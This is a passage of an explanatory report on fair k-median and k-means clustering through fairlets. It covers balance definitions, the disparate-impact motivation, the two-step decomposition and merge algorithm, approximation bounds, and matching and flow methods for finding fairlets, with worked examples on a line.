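# Fairlets: building balanced groups of points before k-median clustering

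## What makes a clustering fair, and why does ordinary clustering fail to be?

Clustering divides a set of objects into groups, called clusters, whose members resemble one another. The algorithm uses only the similarities between objects, with no correct answers supplied in advance. When the objects are people from protected groups, such as women and men, fair clustering also requires every cluster to contain those groups in an acceptable ratio. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), first presented in 2017, introduced both this problem and a way to solve it with fairlets, which are small sets of points that already have the required ratio.

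Suppose a bank sorts ten thousand loan applicants into five groups by income, debts and years in their current job, then sets loan terms for each group. If one group is almost entirely male and gets the best rate, the bank has favoured men, even though it never asked applicants their sex. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, list loan disbursement, recruitment, student evaluation and college admissions among the areas where clustering supports decisions about people.

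### Distances, centres and costs

To group applicants, the bank needs to measure the distance between any two of them. A distance function d is a metric if d(x, y) is zero when x and y coincide and positive otherwise, if d(x, y) = d(y, x), and if d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) for every three points. The last condition, the triangle inequality, means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly, and most proofs about fairlets use it. For applicants described by numbers, the usual choice is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, after rescaling so that dollars of income do not outweigh years of employment.

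The three standard clustering objectives each use k centres, one per cluster, and penalise the distance from each point x to the centre of its cluster, c(x). Suppose five applicants differ only in income, at 20, 22, 24, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, and the bank wants k = 2 clusters. The best split under all three objectives is {20, 22, 24} and {60, 70}, but its value differs between them.

| Objective | Cost to minimise | Cost of the best split |
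| --- | --- | --- |
| k-center | maxₓ d(x, c(x)), the largest distance from any point to its centre | 10 |
| k-median | Σₓ d(x, c(x)), the sum of the distances | 14 |
| k-means | Σₓ d(x, c(x))², the sum of the squared distances | 58 |

In this example, the k-center and k-median centres are actual applicants, at 22 and 60. A k-means centre is the average of its cluster, so the second one is at 65, where there is no applicant. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) concentrated on k-median because a single remote point can determine the k-center objective value for a whole dataset.

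All three problems are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of points, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Researchers therefore use algorithms whose results are provably close to the best possible. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its cost can exceed the best possible cost, so a k-median algorithm with ratio 2 would never return a cost above 28 for the five applicants. For k-center, a greedy method that Gonzalez published in 1985 achieves a ratio of 2. It starts from any point and repeatedly adds the point furthest from its existing centres as a new centre. For k-median, the best ratio available to Chierichetti and colleagues in 2017 was 1 + √3 + ε, or about 2.73. These ratios describe the worst case, and the k-median method used in their own experiments does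 much better in practice than its ratio of 5.

### Colour and balance

None of these costs depends on which protected group a point belongs to. Chierichetti and colleagues represent the groups by giving every point a colour, red or blue, in addition to its coordinates. Colour does not affect the distances between points.

The balance of a set of points is the count of the rarer colour divided by the count of the more common one. Four reds and six blues have a balance of 4/6, five of each have a balance of 1, and a set with only one colour has a balance of 0. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. For example, eight red and twelve blue applicants could be split into one cluster with six of each and another with two reds and six blues. These clusters have balances of 1 and 1/3, so the clustering has a balance of 1/3. An average over the clusters would understate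 the imbalance in the second one.

No clustering can have a higher balance than the dataset itself. Those twenty applicants have a balance of 8/12, and if every cluster had more than eight reds for every twelve blues, there would be more than eight reds in total.

For whole numbers r and b, with b no larger than r, a clustering is (r,b)-fair if every cluster has balance at least b/r. Equivalently, the rarer colour must make up at least b/(r + b) of each cluster, which is one third for (2,1). Either colour can be the rarer one, despite the letters r and b, so a (2,1)-fair cluster may hold four reds and two blues, or two reds and four blues.

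That is enough to state the (r,b)-fair k-median problem, here in the form that Backurs and colleagues use. The input is a set P of n points with distances between them, a colour for each point, the number of clusters k, and whole numbers r and b such that P itself has balance at least b/r. The task is to choose k centres and assign every point of P to one of them so that

- every cluster has balance at least b/r, and
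- the total distance Σₓ d(x, c(x)) is as small as possible.

Using one of the other two costs instead gives fair k-center or fair k-means. Every fair clustering is also a valid solution to the colour-blind problem (ordinary clustering, which ignores colour), so the best fair cost can equal the best colour-blind cost but can't be lower.

### Where the demand for balance comes from

Chierichetti and colleagues took their idea of fairness from disparate impact, a doctrine in American anti-discrimination law about rules that look neutral but have widely different outcomes for different groups. The doctrine grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores, both of which correlated with race. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the black employees, regardless of what the company had intended, according to the introduction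 to Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Lawyers distinguish disparate impact from disparate treatment, which is intended discrimination. Disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, gave the doctrine a numerical test by generalising the "80 percent rule" that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had advocated. The test divides the share of minority applicants who get the favourable outcome by the share of majority applicants who get it. A result of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. If a bank approves 30% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, the ratio is 0.6.

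A clustering has no favourable outcome to count, so Chierichetti and colleagues applied the requirement to the make-up of the clusters instead. The link between balance and outcomes is easiest to see in an evenly split pool. Suppose there are 60 reds and 60 blues, and the bank approves only the members of one cluster, which holds 20 reds and 40 blues. A third of the reds and two thirds of the blues get loans, so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.5, the same as the cluster's balance. In an evenly split pool, a clustering with balance above 0.8 would prevent such a bank from violating the 80 percent rule, but a (2,1)-fair clustering might not. This assumes that the bank treats all members of a cluster alike. If it doesn't, balance may not be the right aim.

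### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

A bank can still have this problem even if it never records sex or race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and explains that it fails because other data can also encode the protected attribute. Months of someone's online activity may reveal their group even if nobody knows which part of the record does so. In the familiar example of redlining, lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods, and address serves as a proxy for race.

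The argument of Feldman and colleagues makes this measurable. If the bank that approves 30% of minority and 50% of majority applicants decided using only income and debts, an outsider who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone approved belongs to the majority and everyone refused to the minority. That guess is wrong for 30% of the minority and 50% of the majority, an average error of 40%, where coin-flipping would give 50%. So income and debts must have contained some information about group membership. Feldman and colleagues prove in general that if a decision rule has disparate impact, then someone can predict the protected attribute from the remaining features with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority that the rule selects. The bound is weak when β is small. With β = 0.3 it is 46.25%, well above the 40% error of the simple guess.

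Some evidence also comes from practice, though it concerns ranking rather than clustering. According to Mantuano and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that removing race from a decision-support system for college admissions made the top-ranked pool less diverse without raising its academic merit.

If red and blue applicants tend to have different incomes, they occupy different regions of the space in which the algorithm measures distance, so compact clusters will tend to follow the colours. Mantuano and colleagues built an extreme case with 21 points in three equal groups, which they divided into three clusters. The clustering with the lowest k-means objective put each group in its own cluster, for a balance of 0. Another clustering had a balance of 1 but a higher objective. They designed the dataset to show this conflict, so it shows how unbalanced the optimum can be but not how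 often this happens.

An algorithm therefore has to use colour to produce balanced clusters reliably. This conflicts somewhat with the doctrine of disparate impact, which Chierichetti and colleagues summarise as requiring that nobody explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions and that decisions not differ disproportionately between groups. Their method pursues the second requirement by giving up the first, at least while the clusters are forming. A loan officer who later sees only the cluster labels might still not know anyone's colour.

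The law has also changed since 2017. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer credit, issued a final rule that removes the "effects test" from its lending regulation. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. In June, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines for employers are unconstitutional. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this opinion does not amend the statute or bind courts. Two organisations sued over the credit rule on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. These changes weaken the legal reason for an American lender to want balanced clusters.

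### When the nearest centre is the wrong one

Ordinary clustering algorithms depend on each point belonging to the cluster with the nearest centre, and adding a colour condition to k-median removes this property. Chierichetti and colleagues show this with a figure of six points, a, b, c and x, y, z. A colour-blind k-center algorithm puts a, b and c in one cluster, centred at a, and x, y and z in another, centred at z. A fair clustering may have to cut across these groups. In the one they draw, x shares a cluster with a even though it is closer to z.

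In a smaller example, two red points lie at 0 and 1 on a line, two blue points lie at 10 and 11, and the centres are at 0 and 11. If every point joins its nearest centre, the clusters are {0, 1} and {10, 11}, with a k-median cost of 2 and a balance of 0. The lowest-cost assignment to the same centres with a balance of 1 sends the point at 10 to the centre at 0 and the point at 1 to the centre at 11, which raises the cost to 20. Each of these two points is then assigned to a centre ten units away, although the other centre is only one unit away.

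The clustering changed completely even though the centres stayed the same. In the ordinary problem, a list of centres is a full answer because each point simply goes to the closest centre. In the fair problem, the answer must also include an assignment function, usually written α, which gives every point the number of its cluster. The bank therefore cannot place a new applicant just by checking which centre is nearest.

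Standard algorithms have the nearest-centre rule built in. Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method for k-means, alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its points. The assignment step ignores colour, so the clusters can come out unbalanced however long the algorithm runs. Local search for k-median tries exchanging one centre for another point and keeps the exchange if the total distance from points to their centres falls, so it has to evaluate a great many sets of centres. Without colours, each evaluation is easy because it only requires computing n × k distances and taking the smallest for each point. With colours, whether a blue point may join a cluster depends on how many reds join it, so the points can't be assigned one at a time. Each evaluation becomes an optimisation problem called fair assignment, in which the points must be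 assigned to fixed centres with the smallest total distance that lets every cluster meet the colour constraint.

A standard algorithm's guarantee may no longer hold if points are then moved between clusters to correct the ratios. Gonzalez's ratio of 2 applies to distances from points to their nearest centres, so it does not cover a point that has been moved to another centre.

### Before, during or after

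*Fair Clustering with Clusterlets* (2025) and *Interpretable Fair Clustering* (2025) both classify fair clustering methods as pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing, depending on whether they consider colour before, during or after clustering.

Pre-processing changes or regroups the data so that an ordinary clustering algorithm then produces fair clusters. In-processing changes the algorithm itself. Mantuano and colleagues, for example, keep Lloyd's alternation but replace its nearest-centre step with an integer program (an optimisation over whole-number choices) that includes the colour constraints. Other methods add a penalty for imbalance to the clustering objective. According to *Fair Clustering with Clusterlets*, most fair clustering methods are in-processing methods. Post-processing corrects the output of a colour-blind algorithm, for instance by keeping the centres and solving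 the fair assignment problem once.

The categories of fair clustering methods are not strict. *Interpretable Fair Clustering* classifies fair coresets, which are small weighted summaries of a dataset, as pre-processing. But Mantuano and colleagues point out that a coreset does not preserve fairness by itself. Someone still has to run a fair clustering algorithm on the summary, with fewer points but the same fairness constraints.

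Fairlets are a pre-processing method, because all the work on colour happens before any of the k centres are chosen. *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness* (2022) calls them perhaps the best-known example of pre-processing. Once the fairlets are built, a colour-blind algorithm assigns one representative point from each fairlet to its nearest centre. The other points in the fairlet are assigned to the same centre, even if another centre is closer to them.

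## What is a fairlet, and why does merging fairlets give fair clusters?

For an (r,b)-fair clustering with two colours, where r and b have no common factor, a fairlet is a set of at most r + b points with a balance of at least b/r. If the bank wants (2,1)-fair groups of applicants, each fairlet is either a pair with one red and one blue applicant or a triple with two of one colour and one of the other.

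A fairlet decomposition assigns every point in the dataset to exactly one fairlet. Each fairlet has a centre, and the k-median cost of the decomposition is the total distance from each point to the centre of its fairlet. A decomposition is therefore already a fair clustering, but with many tiny clusters. The bank's ten thousand applicants would form between 3,334 and 5,000 fairlets.

Definitions vary slightly. Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018), in *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, call a fair set a fairlet only if it cannot be split into smaller fair sets. This makes no difference for (2,1), but for (3,2) the size limit of five also allows a set of two reds and two blues, which can be split into two pairs. When b = 1 and r = t, the indivisible sets are exactly the 1:t fairlets, which have one point of one colour and between one and t points of the other.

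### A union of fairlets keeps the balance

Suppose fairlet number i has Rᵢ reds and Bᵢ blues. Either colour may be the rarer one, so a balance of at least b/r amounts to two inequalities:

b·Rᵢ ≤ r·Bᵢ and b·Bᵢ ≤ r·Rᵢ

If we merge any collection of disjoint fairlets, adding their inequalities shows that the resulting cluster, with R reds and B blues, satisfies b·R ≤ r·B and b·B ≤ r·R. Its balance is therefore also at least b/r. This means an algorithm that ignores colour and merges whole fairlets will always produce fair clusters, though their points may be far from their centres.

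Merging fairlets can also raise the balance. A fairlet with two red points and one blue point has a balance of 1/2, as does a fairlet with one red point and two blue points. Merging them gives three points of each color, for a balance of 1.

This argument isn't limited to two colours. Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, point out that it works for any rule that is a linear inequality in the number of points of each colour in a cluster, provided the inequality has no constant term. One of their examples is a rule that a project team must have at least one mentor for every three trainees. A limit of fifty people per cluster does have a constant term, and merging can break it.

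### Every fair cluster splits into fairlets

The best fair clustering is always a union of fairlets, so an algorithm that only merges fairlets does not rule it out. To see why, take a fair cluster with R reds and B blues, where R is at least as large as B. Chierichetti and colleagues describe how to split a set whose balance is exactly b/r. Their procedure also covers clusters with a higher balance if we add one extra case, which we handle first.

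1. If B ≤ b, the whole set is already a fairlet. It has at most b blues, and the balance condition allows at most rB/b reds, which is no more than r.
2. If B > b and R − B ≥ r − b, remove r reds and b blues as one fairlet. The remaining points still satisfy the condition, because b(R − r) ≤ r(B − b) is just b·R ≤ r·B with the same amount subtracted from both sides. Start again with these points.
3. If B > b and R − B < r − b, remove b blues and b + (R − B) reds. That is fewer than r reds, so the removed set is a fairlet. The remaining points have equal numbers of each colour and can form red-blue pairs.

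From a (2,1)-fair cluster of five reds and three blues, the procedure removes two triples and leaves a pair. It does not matter which reds and blues it takes.

The cost of the best fairlet decomposition is a lower bound on OPT, the k-median cost of the best fair clustering with k clusters. Suppose we split each cluster in that clustering into fairlets, and every fairlet keeps the centre of its original cluster. The distances don't change, so this decomposition costs OPT, and choosing a better centre for each fairlet can't raise the cost.

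The last step assumes that a fairlet's centre may lie anywhere a cluster's centre may lie, but Chierichetti and colleagues and Backurs and colleagues both choose it from the fairlet's own points. This makes no difference for pairs, because by the triangle inequality no outside centre has a lower cost than either of the two points. It can matter for larger fairlets. For example, if two red points and a blue point lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the middle, and k = 1, then a centre in the middle gives a cost of 3, but a centre at a corner gives 2√3, or about 3.46. Backurs and colleagues treat the inequality as straightforward, but strictly speaking it fails here. However, averaging over all possible choices of inside centre shows that in a fairlet of s points, the best one has at most 2(1 − 1/s) times the cost of the best centre anywhere. That factor is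 1 for pairs and 4/3 for triples, and it is always less than 2.

*Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each fairlet an "anchor", which can be any point in the dataset, even one outside the fairlet.

### The two-step algorithm

These facts reduce fair clustering to finding a cheap fairlet decomposition and then merging the fairlets with a colour-blind algorithm. Backurs and colleagues write out the second step in a form close to this one, in which |Fi| is the number of points in fairlet Fi:

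```
Input:   coloured points P, whole numbers r and b, number of clusters k

Step 1   Divide P into fairlets F1, ..., Fm at low total cost.

Step 2   Start with an empty list Y.
         For each fairlet Fi:
             choose a point yi of Fi as its representative
             add |Fi| copies of yi to Y
         Run a colour-blind k-median algorithm on Y.
         For each fairlet Fi:
             put all points of Fi in the cluster that contains yi

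Output:  the k clusters and their centres
```

When there are two colour groups of equal size, Step 1 is a matching problem. Harder cases require network flow or trees. In Step 2, each fairlet's representative is also its centre.

The copies are needed because a whole fairlet moves with its representative. Suppose the bank wants one (4,1)-fair group and has three fairlets on a line: two pairs at 0 and a fairlet of five at 10. With a single copy of each representative, the colour-blind algorithm would be given two points at 0 and one at 10, and would put the centre at 0. Five applicants would then be ten units from their centre, for a total distance of 50. A centre at 10 would reduce the total to 40, because only four applicants are at 0. With four copies at 0 and five at 10, the algorithm puts the centre at 10.

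If all fairlets have the same size, as red-blue pairs do, the copies multiply the total distance of every clustering by the same number, so they don't affect which clustering is best. An algorithm that accepts weighted points can give each representative a weight of |Fi| instead of copying it. The copies of a representative all lie in the same place, so if the algorithm splits them between two equally close centres, moving them all to one of the two doesn't increase the total distance.

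### An example on a line

Suppose four red points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10, four blue points lie at 3, 11, 12 and 13, and we want k = 2 clusters. If we ignore colour, the best clustering is {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13}. The distances to the median sum to 4 in each cluster, for a total of 8. The first cluster has three reds and one blue, and the second has one red and three blues, so the balance is 1/3.

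For a balance of 1, the fairlets must be red-blue pairs. Here are three of the possible pairings.

| Pairs | Distances | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3, 10–11, 0–12, 1–13 | 1 + 1 + 12 + 12 | 26 |
| 0–3, 1–11, 2–12, 10–13 | 3 + 10 + 10 + 3 | 26 |
| 0–13, 1–12, 2–11, 10–3 | 13 + 11 + 9 + 7 | 40 |

The total distance within pairs is at least 26 for any pairing. Three reds and only one blue lie to the left of the gap between 3 and 10, so at least two pairs must span it, which adds at least 14. By the same count, the six one-unit gaps add at least 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

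We now run Step 2 on the pairing 2–3, 10–11, 0–12, 1–13, with the red point of each pair as its representative. The list Y holds two copies each of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The best colour-blind clustering of this list puts 0, 1 and 2 together with a centre at 1 and leaves 10 on its own, for a total distance of 4. Adding each blue point to its partner's cluster gives {0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13} and {10, 11}, which are both perfectly balanced. The distances to the centres are now 27 in the first cluster and 1 in the second, for a total of 28.

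The centre at 1 was the best choice for the representatives, but not for the full cluster. Moving it to 2 or 3 lowers the total distance to 26. No fair clustering can have a smaller total than the pairing with the smallest total distance, so 26 is the optimum. Perfect balance more than triples the total of 8 obtained when colour is ignored.

If the pairing has a total distance of 40, merging its pairs can't bring the total below 40. The distances from two points to a shared centre always add up to at least the distance between the points, so every clustering that keeps those pairs together has a total distance of at least 40. A single cluster of all eight points also has a total of 40, with a centre anywhere from 3 to 10, so the bank would gain nothing from a second cluster.

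### What the merge step can add

The general cost bound needs only the triangle inequality. Let x be a point in fairlet Fi, with representative yi, and let c be the centre that yi receives in Step 2. Then

d(x, c) ≤ d(x, yi) + d(yi, c)

Summing over all points gives the cost of the final clustering on the left. On the right, the first terms add up to the decomposition cost. The distance d(yi, c) occurs once for every point of Fi, so the second terms add up to the cost of clustering the copies. Hence:

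final cost ≤ decomposition cost + cost of clustering the copies

This inequality is Lemma 6 in the 2017 paper by Chierichetti and colleagues, which states it as an equality. Their proof uses the triangle inequality, so it establishes only an upper bound. The two sides can differ, as in the line example, where the final cost was 28 before the centre moved and the right-hand side is 26 + 4 = 30. The approximation guarantees still hold because they need only the upper bound.

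For k-center, the sums become maxima and the copies are unnecessary. As Arutyunova and colleagues put it, if the decomposition has cost φ and the clustering of the anchors has cost ρ, the fair clustering has cost at most ρ + φ.

### Three accountings for k-median

Turning the bound into an approximation ratio requires comparing both terms with OPT. If the algorithm that finds the fairlets has approximation ratio α (in this section α no longer means the assignment function), the decomposition costs at most α times the best decomposition, and so at most α·OPT. If the colour-blind k-median algorithm has approximation ratio β, clustering the copies costs at most β times the best clustering of the copies. How that best clustering compares with OPT is still unclear, and the papers differ on this point.

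Chierichetti and colleagues take the optimal k-median objective for the copies to be at most OPT, though their paper gives no separate argument for this. Their approximation ratio for perfectly balanced clusters is 2 + √3 + ε, the sum of 1 for an optimal pairing and 1 + √3 + ε for the k-median algorithm. For 1:t fairlets, t replaces the 1 for the pairing, which gives t + 1 + √3 + ε. Both ratios have the form α + β.

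Backurs and colleagues bound the cost more carefully. The representatives are some of the original points, so clustering one copy of each costs no more than clustering the whole dataset without regard to colour, which costs at most OPT. But each representative may have up to r + b copies, so the cost could be r + b times as high. Their approximation ratio is therefore α + (r + b)β, which gets worse as the permitted imbalance grows, because the fairlets get larger.

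Bercea and colleagues change the algorithm. They don't cluster representatives at all. A colour-blind algorithm, whose ratio they call γ, first clusters every point of the dataset. Let c(p) be the centre it gives to point p, and let zᵢ be the centre of fairlet Fᵢ. Within each fairlet they look for the point pᵢ with the smallest value of d(zᵢ, p) + d(p, c(p)), which is the length of the trip from the fairlet's centre, through p, to p's own cluster centre. The whole fairlet then goes to c(pᵢ). For any point p of the fairlet,

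d(p, c(pᵢ)) ≤ d(p, zᵢ) + d(zᵢ, pᵢ) + d(pᵢ, c(pᵢ)) ≤ 2d(p, zᵢ) + d(p, c(p))

The second inequality holds because pᵢ had the shortest trip, so replacing it with p cannot make the trip shorter. Summing over all points bounds the total cost by twice the decomposition cost plus the cost of the colour-blind clustering. This gives a ratio of 2α + γ, which does not depend on the size of the fairlets. In the line example, with colour-blind centres at 1 and 11 and the red points as fairlet centres, this method produces the same two clusters as before, again at a cost of 28 before any recentring. The bound is 2 × 26 + 8 = 60.

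The last two columns of this table show the ratios if both subroutines were exact, so that α, β and γ were all 1.

| Accounting | What the colour-blind algorithm clusters | Ratio | (1,1)-fair | (5,1)-fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chierichetti and colleagues | copies of representatives | α + β | 2 | 2 |
| Backurs and colleagues | copies of representatives | α + (r + b)β | 3 | 7 |
| Bercea and colleagues | all points | 2α + γ | 3 | 3 |

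Of the last two methods, the one that clusters all points has the better guarantee when α is smaller than (r + b − 1)β, which is usually true if the fairlets are close to optimal. A fast tree-based decomposition can have a large α, and then doubling α may be worse than multiplying β by r + b.

### Does any representative do?

Chierichetti et al. and Backurs et al. both let any point of a fairlet serve as its representative. The following calculation, which is original to this report, suggests that the choice matters.

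Suppose n red points share one location, and n blue points each lie at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from one another. If we want one cluster with a balance of 1, the best centre is the reds' location. The reds then add nothing to the total distance and each blue adds 1, so OPT = n. Every red-blue pairing also has a total distance of n, so any pairing Step 1 picks is optimal.

Suppose that the representatives are all blue and that the colour-blind algorithm must choose its centre from among them. The second condition is realistic because Backurs and colleagues used a k-medoids routine in their experiments, and such routines normally pick centres from the points they receive. Whichever blue point the algorithm picks, the n reds are at distance 1 from it and the other n − 1 blues are at distance 2, so the total distance is n + 2(n − 1) = 3n − 2.

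For large n this is almost three times the optimum, even though both steps were solved exactly. The α + β accounting gives a factor of 2, so it does not hold for an arbitrary representative, at least when centres have to be representatives. The example is consistent with the published figure of 2 + √3 + ε, which is about 3.73. The factor can also exceed 2 in ordinary Euclidean space. With the hub at the origin and each blue one unit along its own axis, the blues are √2 apart and the k-median cost of the result is n + √2(n − 1), or about 2.41n.

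Choosing each representative at random from its fairlet largely repairs this. In a fairlet of s points, each point has a 1/s chance of becoming the representative, and the representative gets s copies. For any fixed set of centres, the expected cost of the copies therefore equals the cost of the original points:

s × (1/s) × Σₓ d(x, c(x)) = Σₓ d(x, c(x))

So the best clustering of the copies costs at most OPT on average, and the factor r + b disappears. For pairs, the decomposition cost is the same whichever point is the representative, so the expected ratio is α + β, as in the 2017 analysis. In larger fairlets, a random point may be a poor centre, but by the earlier averaging argument it increases the expected decomposition cost by a factor of at most 2(1 − 1/s). The expected ratio is therefore below 2α + β.

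In the hub example, choosing representatives at random lets the algorithm place its centre at the hub unless all n representatives are blue, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10, the expected cost is about 10.02, compared with 28 for the all-blue choice.

*Fair Clustering with Multiple Colors* (Böhm, Fazzone and colleagues, 2020) gives a repair that doesn't use randomness. It takes all the representatives from one colour, repeats the procedure for every other colour, and keeps the result with the lowest cost. The paper proves a ratio of β + 2 for any number of equally large groups. With two groups, one of the colours accounts for at most half of OPT in the best fair clustering, so clustering two copies of each of its points costs at most OPT. Trying both colours therefore guarantees a ratio of α + β. In the hub example, taking all the representatives from red gives the optimum.

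These repaired ratios hold when centres may lie anywhere the original problem allows. If centres have to be representatives, the β term can double, because the best centres chosen from a set of points can give a total distance up to twice that of the best centres overall. The simplest precaution is to let the colour-blind algorithm cluster the representatives but choose its centres from the full dataset.

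### Centroids for k-means

The choice of representative is much easier for k-means, where costs are squared distances and a centre may be any location in space. The natural representative of a fairlet F is its centroid μ, the average of its points. For every possible centre c,

Σ ‖x − c‖² = Σ ‖x − μ‖² + |F|·‖μ − c‖²

where both sums run over the points x of F. To see why, write x − c as (x − μ) + (μ − c) and expand the square. The cross terms add up to 2(μ − c)·Σ(x − μ), and this is zero because the deviations from an average cancel out.

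The first term on the right is the cost of the fairlet, and the second is the cost of |F| copies of its centroid. With centroids, the final cost therefore equals the decomposition cost plus the cost of clustering the copies. Lemma 6 wrongly states this equality for k-median.

*Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means* (Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler, 2018) extends fairlets to k-means for two equally large groups. Each fairlet is a pair of points x and y, one from each group. Both points lie ‖x − y‖/2 from their centroid, so the pair costs ‖x − y‖²/2. The algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total cost, clusters the centroids, and assigns both points of each pair to the centre of their centroid's cluster.

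Squaring the distances changes which pairing is best. In the line example, two pairings tied at 26 for k-median. For k-means, the one with two very short and two very long pairs (2–3, 10–11, 0–12, 1–13) has a cost of 145, while the other (0–3, 1–11, 2–12, 10–13) has a cost of 109. The second pairing's centroids are 1.5, 6, 7 and 11.5. Grouping the first three, with each centroid counted twice, adds 34.33. The resulting clusters are {0, 1, 2, 3, 11, 12} and {10, 13}, and computing their k-means cost directly also gives 109 + 34.33 = 143.33.

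The approximation ratios for k-means are still higher than for k-median. An exact formula for the final objective value doesn't bound the objective value of clustering the centroids relative to OPT, and squared distances satisfy only a weaker triangle inequality, ‖x − z‖² ≤ 2‖x − y‖² + 2‖y − z‖². Schmidt and colleagues prove a ratio of 5.5β + 1 when the colour-blind k-means algorithm has ratio β. They also suggest keeping the centres and computing the best fair assignment of all the points to them, which takes little computation. This may break up the original pairs, but it can't increase the objective value.

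The same merge step is still in use. Cheng and colleagues begin with many small fair "fragment clusters", run a k-means algorithm on their weighted centroids, and combine the fragments that receive the same centre. Their fragments are looser than fairlets because a point may belong partly to several of them. Assigning each point to a single cluster can then leave a cluster up to two points outside its colour bounds when the groups don't overlap, but the approximation ratio improves to 2β + 1 + ε, from 4β + 1 + ε in an earlier method by Song, Mo and Ding. The improvement comes from how they choose the fragments. When a point is divided among several fragments, the average of their centroids represents it, and the new method adds a penalty for the squared distance between the point and that average.

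## How are good fairlets found, and when is that hard?

The two-step algorithm needs fairlets whose points lie close together, and how hard these are to find depends on the required ratio of reds to blues. If there are as many reds as blues and every cluster must be perfectly balanced, the fairlets are red-blue pairs, and methods known since the 1950s find the pairing with the smallest total distance. For 1:t fairlets, Chierichetti and colleagues built a flow network that finds good ones but not always the best. They also proved that finding the best ones is NP-hard for every t of 3 or more.

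### Pairs for k-median

A large dataset has too many possible pairings to try them all. Four red points and four blue points can be paired in 24 ways, but with 5,000 of each, the number of pairings has 16,326 digits.

The points form a graph in which each point is a node and an edge joins every red point to every blue point, weighted by the distance between them. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge runs between the two colours. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every node exactly once, so the perfect matchings are exactly the ways to divide the data into red-blue pairs. The total weight of a matching is the k-median cost of its pairs, since either point of a pair is a best possible centre. The task is therefore to find the perfect matching with the smallest total weight.

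Pairing the closest points first doesn't always minimize the total distance within pairs. Suppose two blue points lie at 0 and 5 on a line, and two red points at 3 and 8. The closest red and blue points are at 3 and 5, but pairing them leaves 0 with 8, for a total of 10. Pairing 0 with 3 and 5 with 8 gives a total of 6.

Standard matching algorithms avoid this problem by undoing earlier choices. Each round adds one pair. The algorithm considers paths from an unpaired red point to an unpaired blue point that alternate between edges outside the current matching and edges inside it, and picks the one that increases the total distance least. It then adds the path's outside edges to the matching and removes its inside edges. In the example, the first round pairs 3 with 5. The second round finds the path 8–5–3–0, so it adds the edges 8–5 and 3–0 and removes 5–3. This increases the total by 3 −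 2 + 3 = 4, to 6, whereas adding the direct edge 8–0 would increase it by 8. After every round, the matching has the smallest total distance possible for that number of pairs, so the last round gives an optimal decomposition.

### Pairs for k-center

For k-center, only the longest distance matters. Chierichetti and colleagues choose a threshold τ, keep only the edges of length at most τ, and test whether the remaining graph has a perfect matching. The smallest τ that passes the test must be one of the red-blue distances. Raising τ never destroys a matching, so a binary search can find this value by testing the middle distance in the sorted list and discarding half the list each time. With 5,000 points of each colour, there are 25 million distances, and the search takes about 25 tests.

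In the previous section's example, the reds are at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the blues are at 3, 11, 12 and 13. A threshold of 9 fails because the reds at 0 and 1 can both reach only the blue at 3. A threshold of 10 allows the pairing 0–3, 1–11, 2–12, 10–13. The pairing 2–3, 10–11, 0–12, 1–13 has the same total distance for k-median, but its longest distance is 12.

Chierichetti and colleagues stated in 2017 that the longest pair is never longer than the radius of the best fair clustering (the largest distance from a point to its centre). Bercea and colleagues pointed out that it can be up to twice as long, since two points can each be within the radius of a shared centre and still be twice the radius apart. For instance, suppose three roads of length 1 meet at a junction, with a red point at the junction and one red and two blue points at the far ends. A single cluster centred at the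 junction has radius 1, but the red point at the end of a road has to pair with a blue point at the end of another, which is 2 away.

With this correction, the original argument gives a ratio of 4 for perfectly balanced k-center, not the published 3. Bercea and colleagues also found a repair. For each red point r and blue point b, they find the point x in the dataset that minimises the larger of d(r, x) and d(b, x), and use that larger distance as the edge weight. The pair at the road ends then has weight 1, with the junction as its centre. The largest weight can no longer exceed the optimal radius, so the ratio of 3 holds again. This requires an extra search over the dataset for every pair.

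### Building 1:t fairlets with a flow

Now suppose the bank accepts a balance of 1/t, where t is a whole number above 1. A 1:t fairlet is a star with one point of one colour as its hub and up to t points of the other colour as its leaves. (In a pair, either point can be the hub.) A matching can't produce stars with more than one leaf, because it gives each point only one partner. It is also unclear at the start which points should be hubs, and some fairlets may have red hubs and others blue ones.

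Chierichetti and colleagues turn the search for good fairlets into a minimum-cost flow problem. In such a problem, some nodes of a network supply units of a good and others demand them. Each edge has a capacity and a cost per unit, and the task is to ship everything at the lowest total cost. If all supplies, demands and capacities are whole numbers, some optimal flow sends a whole number of units along every edge, and known algorithms find such a flow in polynomial time.

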